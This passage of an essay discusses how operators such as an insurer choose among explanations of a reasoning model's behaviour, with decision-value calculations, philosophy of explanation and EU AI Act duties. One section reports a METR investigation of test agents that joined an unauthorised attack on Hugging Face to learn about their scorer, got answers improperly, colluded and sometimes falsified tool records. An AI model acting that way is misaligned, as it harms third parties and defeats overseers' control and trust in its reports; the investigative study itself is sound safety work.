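Two assistants could write the same 3,000-token trace about the policy number, word for word, for different reasons. In one, a feature for mismatched surnames prompts each return to the question. In the other, the contradictory instructions set off a habit of rechecking numbers, and the surnames have no effect. Ablating the surname feature would shorten only one assistant's reasoning, and nobody could tell from the trace which one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about what a speaker has experienced. Someone who saw a dog bark and someone who has only read about dogs can write the same sentence, and a reader couldn't tell from it which of them had seen the dog.

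Marr's work suggests a way to distinguish the two assistants from outside. Different procedures for the same task tend to fail in different ways when they lack information or reach their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio relied mainly on this kind of evidence when they rejected their own first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. The insurer could give both assistants a claim with matching surnames and see which one still dwelt. This method would fail if the two wrote the same traces on every input, but then the difference would not affect any decision about inputs.

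Two developers could arrive at exactly the same weights by different routes, though with billions of weights this would be an absurd coincidence. Suppose the first used a scoring rule that penalised missed discrepancies, and the second fine-tuned its model on the work of fussy auditors. The two models would respond identically to every prompt and every intervention on their activations. They would also respond identically to the same further training, such as a length penalty, if it started from the weights alone and used the same seed. But only the first developer could prevent the habit in its next model by dropping the rule, and even a complete account of the mechanism couldn't be used to work out which developer that was.

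This case also raises a question about reasons. Yablo cites Hilary Putnam's argument that what a thought is about can depend on things outside the thinker, so two people who are alike inside may have beliefs with different truth conditions. If the same is true of models, identical activations might concern insurance policies in one model and library cards in another with a different history. Models may not have contents of this sort at all, but the two would dwell for equally long whether or not they do.

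Finally, a developer might train a model twice with the same data and rewards, changing only the seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. One of the resulting models might dwell on mismatched surnames while the other doesn't. The scoring rule can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both models. It also can't explain differences between two runs of one model, such as the 450 tokens on one day and 3,000 on the next.

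Dretske's critics complained about a similar gap. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), they thought he had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but not what the state's content contributes to each individual movement. The paper argues that his approach can cover individual movements too. *Position* (2026), which is about models' descriptions of themselves, separates property explanations, which identify what many cases share, from counterfactual explanations, which compare two nearly identical cases. A claim about training can take either form, but the counterfactual form compares two sets of training examples, not two runs of the same model.

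A training cause can still support a claim about how likely it is that a single episode depended on it. Suppose the model dwells on 60 of 100 test claims, and that models trained without the scoring rule dwell on 5 of them on average. At most about 5 of the 60 episodes would have happened anyway, so the share that depended on the rule is at least

(0.60 − 0.05) / 0.60 ≈ 0.92

The developer could be fairly confident that the rule was necessary for any one episode, but it couldn't pick out the exceptions.

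### A criterion for substitution

In each thought experiment, two explanations come apart over some what-if question, and a person who never needs to ask that question loses nothing by having only one of them. This suggests a criterion. One explanation may stand in for another when both give the same answers to the what-if questions on which the decision turns. If Q is the set of those questions, explanation A can stand in for explanation B when

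A(q) = B(q) for every q in Q

Here A(q) is the answer to question q that follows from explanation A. The answers need only be close enough to lead to the same decision. If a trigger test implies that deleting a line would save 2,400 tokens and a circuit implies 2,200, the insurer will delete the line either way.

In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, Gebharter (2023) treats one generalisation as having more explanatory power than another if it can answer a wider range of what-if questions. The criterion for substitution considers only the questions that matter for a decision. Without this restriction, hardly any explanation could replace another, because any two that differ in substance will disagree on some question, or one will have no answer to it. Requiring only that both predict what the model will do next would be too lenient. Like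 a barometer reading that predicts a storm, an explanation can predict behaviour without identifying anything we could change to prevent it.

Applying the criterion requires both kinds of explanation, but only for a sample of cases. The developer could trace circuits on ten claims and compare the results with the insurer's trigger tests. If they agreed, the insurer could rely on trigger tests for similar claims until the developer changed the model.

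The criterion need not make explanation subjective, even though people face different decisions, and Räz's discussion of context helps show why. A person's situation can determine which question is relevant without changing the correct answer. For example, whether deleting a line would shorten the trace doesn't depend on who wants to know. Researchers who want to understand a model for its own sake have no short list of questions, so the criterion allows them few substitutions, which seems right.

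### Applying the criterion

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) provides evidence against using a stated rationale in place of a mechanism. In an experiment on affordable housing, asking models for a rationale before their answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices, so requesting a rationale can change the process it is meant to explain. This problem is smaller for reasoning traces, which a reasoning model writes without such a request, but hint experiments show that a trace can omit an influential cue. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can be trained to describe their internal computations. If they can, their explanations might meet the criterion for some questions. For now, the trace is enough when the decision concerns only what the assistant wrote, such as whether a clerk should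 look at the two surnames it mentioned.

For an insurer that only wants shorter traces from its current model, an explanation based on a trigger in the context can stand in for one based on training history. Deleting the contradictory line would help just as much whatever training had made the model sensitive to it. A developer planning the next model also needs the training history, because a habit can reappear without its original trigger, as OpenAI's goblin references did in a model that never had the Nerdy prompt.

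A mechanism can show whether a reason affected what the system did, if researchers know which internal state carries the reason. The state behind the Russian replies did not meet that condition. But a mechanism can't show whether the reason was a good one. For example, an insurer deciding whether to check every claim with mismatched surnames needs to know how often such claims turn out to be wrong, and no circuit in its assistant can show that.

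| Substitution | Question it fails to answer | Finding for or against | Where it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace for mechanism | Would removing this feature shorten the reasoning? | Against: asking for a rationale first changed a fifth to over a third of choices in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* | Decisions about what the assistant wrote |
| Trigger for training cause | Will the next model have the same habit? | Against: OpenAI's goblins returned without the Nerdy prompt | Rewording a prompt for the current model |
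| Mechanism for reasons | Was the question worth pursuing? | For: swapping one unspoken concept for another inside a model changed its answer, so the concept was operative | Testing whether a known reason had an effect |
| Training cause for this episode | Why 3,000 tokens today and 450 yesterday? | Against: changing a trace's opening word could greatly shorten the rest of it, with the same weights | Decisions about many claims at once |

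### Evidence for an explanation

An explanation that can't stand in for another may still be good evidence for it. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) observes that finding the prompts that elicit a behaviour often gives researchers a sense of the training data that influenced it. Suppose the developer thinks that the dwelling came either from its scoring rule or from fine-tuning on insurance auditors' work, and considers these equally likely. It then finds that the model also dwells on mismatched part numbers in engineering documents. If this had a probability of 0.8 under the general rule and 0.2 under the auditors' examples, the probability that the rule was responsible becomes

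(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The prompts have made the rule four times as likely as its rival. But they don't show how much less the system would dwell on the question without the rule, which the developer would want to know before paying for another training run.

An explanation used as evidence for another also needs less rechecking than one used in its place. Once the readings of the Russian replies had led researchers to the faulty training examples, the researchers no longer needed the readings. An insurer that uses traces in place of a mechanism has no independent record like those examples, so it has to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

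## Which explanation an operator needs

An operator needs the explanation that would change the operator's next decision. If two explanations would lead to the same decision, the operator can use whichever is easier to establish, and if no explanation would change the decision, it doesn't need one.

Suppose the insurer can change its setup only once a month, and another month of long traces would cost it £10,000 in delays. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its contradictory instructions are the cause, in which case deleting a line would solve the problem for free, and a 30% chance that the new model dwells whatever the instructions. Going back to last month's model would work in either case but would cost £4,000. If the insurer doesn't know the cause, it should delete the line, at an expected cost of 0.3 × £10,000 = £3,000. If it knew the cause, it would go back to the old model only when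 necessary, at an expected cost of 0.3 × £4,000 = £1,200. Knowing the cause is therefore worth up to £1,800. But if going back cost £12,000, the insurer would never do it, and knowing the cause would be worth nothing for this decision.

One objection is that operators may owe people an explanation even when no action depends on it. Suppose the assistant's checks delayed a payment until after the claimant's rent was due. By the time she asks why, the money has arrived and the insurer has corrected its instructions. An explanation would not change what the insurer does next, but that would be a poor reason to refuse her one.

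The principle covers only what an operator needs for its own choices, not what it owes to other people. Extending it to the claimant's choices, such as whether to complain, correct a record or change insurer, would not be enough, because she may intend none of these things and still have a fair claim to know why the insurer's system caused her trouble. The explanation she gets should also be true, even though a false one that happened to lead to the right repair would serve the insurer's purpose.

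### Matching explanations to people

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) matches explanations to people's roles, using a bank's loan assessment system as an example. A teller enters an applicant's details and receives a risk score, and a back-office employee uses the score to decide on the loan. The applicant is subject to that decision, an examiner such as a regulator audits the system, and its creators build and maintain it.

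Zednik then matches each role to one or more of the questions in Marr's scheme. The teller needs to know what the system does, meaning which outputs follow from which inputs. The back-office employee, the applicant and the examiner need to know why it does this, that is, which real-world facts the score reflects, such as a low income or a foreign birthplace. For Zednik, answering this why-question involves looking at the system's surroundings rather than inside it. The creators need to know how the system works internally and, sometimes, where in the hardware each step happens.

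Only the teller is an "operator" in Zednik's sense. An organisation that runs a system usually has people in several of his roles. At the insurer, a clerk submits claims, a manager approves payments and a compliance officer audits the results, so the company needs answers to why-questions even if the clerk doesn't. Zednik's "why" covers both the data a system learned from and the setting it works in. The insurer has to distinguish the two, because it can change its own forms but not the developer's training data.

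In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) discusses Nora, a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. Three kinds of explanation relate features of her application to the rejection through correlations, causes and counterfactuals, or comparisons with similar applicants. Three more concern the system's design: its mathematics and objective, the features chosen to represent applicants, and the training data. Kasirzadeh argues that people also have to judge these explanations by social and ethical values. An explanation that the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman may be true, but the decision would still be unacceptable.

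Kasirzadeh agrees with Zednik that operators need a description of the inputs and outputs, but she doesn't think it is enough to specify what each role needs to know. In her view, Zednik's scheme neglects values and leaves out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who may question whether a system should use certain features or make the decision at all.

Kasirzadeh's wider view is more useful for an organisation. An assistant that compares surnames will probably delay more claims from people who changed their name when they married. The clerk can do her job without considering this, but the insurer must consider it to choose the check responsibly. Kasirzadeh allows operators to use fewer kinds of explanation when they can justify it, but gives no rule for choosing among them, which the decision principle does. Both proposals predate reasoning models, and neither gives a role to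 a model's own account of its reasons.

### What each kind of access allows

An operator's access to the model determines which explanations it can establish itself.

| Access | Contextual trigger | Mechanistic cause | Training-history cause | Reason-giving account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Can test | Must ask the developer | Must ask the developer | Can collect reasons and check them against known triggers |
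| Open weights | Can test | Can test, with enough skill and computing power | Must usually ask the developer | Can also replace sentences in the full trace |
| Developer running its own model | Can test | Can test | Can audit data and rewards, and retrain at a cost | Can also examine traces that customers don't see |

An operator who can use the model only through an interface can compare it with the previous model, if the provider still offers it. If only the new model dwells on the question, the operator can't find out what the developer changed, but can send the developer the two prompts, the exact model version, the settings and the token counts. The operator can also ask whether training penalised missed discrepancies and whether the next version will have the same habit. A developer can investigate this report much more easily than a complaint that the model thinks too much.

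Access to the weights doesn't include the data and rewards that produced them, but an operator with open weights may still be able to train a habit away without knowing where it came from. Zednik notes that changes inside a system tend to have wider effects than changes to its inputs. That would help an operator that wants to remove a general habit, but could cause trouble for one that only wants to fix how the system handles one form.

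### Cutting cost and delay

The insurer needs to know only the contextual trigger to shorten the traces. Removing the contradiction from claims with mismatched surnames saves about 2,400 tokens per claim. At an invented price of £10 per million tokens, that is 2.4 pence a claim, or £24 per thousand claims. It also saves 48 seconds a claim at 50 tokens a second. The minimal-pair test used 72,000 tokens, which would cost 72 pence at the same price. Savings this small wouldn't cover the cost of a circuit analysis. Before running the minimal-pair test, the insurer should check the reasoning-effort setting, which may have changed with the model.

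The insurer could fix the problem by editing a single line of its instructions. If it accepted the assistant's own explanation, that the surnames differ, it would instead correct forms one at a time.

The test doesn't show which line to edit. If the intake software does confirm who owns each policy, the insurer should delete the order to check again. If it doesn't, the insurer should delete the line that claims it does. The earlier test covered only deleting the claim, so deleting the order would need another 20 runs.

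### Relying on one answer

A clerk deciding whether to follow the assistant's recommendation to pay a claim needs only a justification she can check, for example that the policy lists the claimant under a former surname. The easiest way to check this is to look at the policy record.

An operator would be wrong to explain the long trace as thoroughness and trust the answer more because of it. They would also be wrong to treat the length as a sign of confusion without knowing how the model usually behaves.

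A correct answer doesn't show that the next one will be correct. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Its answers on those photographs would still have been right.

If the insurer wants to stop checking every recommendation, it needs to know what they depend on. It could change the test record so that the former surname belongs to someone else, and see whether the assistant still recommends payment. This is another trigger test, but it measures the answer instead of the length of the trace.

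### Preventing recurrence

The insurer's edit to its instructions may have solved the problem for this model and this kind of claim. But the assistant might also dwell on mismatched dates, and the next model might dwell on surnames even without a contradiction to prompt it. OpenAI's instruction to avoid goblins was similarly a stopgap that left the cause in the weights.

To prevent the habit in future models, someone needs the training-history cause, and only the developer can act on it. The insurer can at least detect a recurrence. It should keep the claims that caused trouble, along with some variants, and run them on each new version before putting it into service. If a new model dwells on a claim in a proportion p of runs, the probability that n runs all miss it is

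(1 − p)ⁿ

If the problem has a 10% chance of appearing in each run, 20 runs would miss it 12% of the time, and 44 runs about 1% of the time. These tests cost little, so the insurer can run them without waiting for the developer's explanation.

### Reporting an incident

If the dwelling causes harm, for example by making hundreds of payments late, the insurer may have to report what happened. A sufficient report would identify the affected claims, the model version and settings, and any trigger the insurer has confirmed. It could include the assistant's stated reasons, but only as statements in the trace, not as the motive. The easiest first step is to save the prompts, traces, tool records and settings, and ask the provider to keep the model version available, because the later tests can't be run without them.

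An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from reasons. OpenAI was testing agents (models that act through software tools) on computer security tasks, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days' work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged without authorisation.

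Many of the agents were preoccupied with how the automated scorer worked. Some of their tasks were impossible to complete as specified, and the agents had found another way to get the expected answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They got this belief from a paper about the benchmark. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the false belief could still explain the behaviour, as the misread surname could in the insurer's case.

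METR had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. METR thinks the two motives were often hard to separate, and it did not have time to check the classifications closely.

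The agents' actions support this account. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help other agents learn about the scorer. This is better evidence than the traces alone, because an agent with no real interest in the scorer would have had little reason to do this.

METR also identified contextual causes. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and some agents had enough budget to run for days. Together with the other causes, these gave OpenAI, which was both operator and developer, enough reason to remove impossible tasks, state how the scoring worked and isolate the agents properly.

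It also shows why some simple remedies might fail. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, so clearer rules might not have stopped them. Correcting their belief about the scorer might have ended the preoccupation, but they could then have submitted the improperly obtained answers.

The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour or how to correct it. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists open questions, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

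The account of the agents' reasons also has weaknesses. About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so METR could not query it or tell some new agents the truth about the scorer to see whether the preoccupation disappeared. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although other instances of that model had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

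### Answering an affected person

The claimant whose payment was late needs to know what caused the delay and what part the assistant played in it. She doesn't need to know how many tokens the assistant used, unless its long reasoning delayed the payment. The easiest first test is to read the claim's records and ask the clerk who handled it. If the clerk put the claim aside for a week after the assistant had finished, explaining why the assistant dwelt on the question would not explain why her payment was late.

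Suppose the dwelling did cause the delay. The insurer might tell her that it would have paid on time if the surnames had matched. This is true, but it leaves out the contradictory instructions, without which the mismatch would have made little difference. It also suggests the problem was her form, when a poor scan might have caused the mismatch. Kasirzadeh warns that companies could use such explanations, which compare one case with a similar one, to hide more important factors.

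Two documents showed different surnames, and the insurer's conflicting instructions turned a short check into a long one. That explanation is sufficient. The insurer has evidence for both parts from its trigger tests and can give the explanation without access to the weights. The assistant's own account of its reasoning is a tempting alternative, but it may also omit the contradiction in the instructions.

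### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the provider's transparency duties also apply to organisations with their own branded chatbots, so an insurer can be both a provider and a deployer.

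Four articles bear most directly on explanation. They concern high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. As adopted in 2024, they require the following, with the last column giving a plain reading of which explanations would be enough:

| Article | Main responsibility | Requirement | Explanation that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that help deployers interpret and use outputs properly, including the system's limits | Known triggers and failures, with information about training data where relevant |
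| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | A design that lets people notice anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or stop the system | Known triggers, and reasons that people can check |
| 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, competent oversight, monitoring, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents | Records of what happened, and confirmed triggers |
| 86 | Deployer | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | The considerations that actually affected the decision |

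An operator should check this wording against the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with the changes marked.

None of the four articles appears to require a circuit or a retraining experiment as an explanation of a particular output. Article 13 can require information about training data, but describing the data doesn't show which part of it caused a habit. A model's stated reasons could help people oversee it under Article 14, if they know how unreliable such reasons can be. Stated reasons alone would not be enough for Article 86, because a reason that had no effect on a decision is not one of the decision's main elements.

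The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed many of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The dates will not move if technical standards arrive late. A system in use by the relevant date generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

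Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so under the Act's original timetable it would apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

The claims assistant may never come under these four articles. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but handling repair claims is a different use. Since 2 August 2026, the insurer has had to make sure that claimants who deal with the assistant directly know it is an AI system. A claimant may also have rights under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, though Zednik notes that lawyers dispute whether it creates a right to an explanation.
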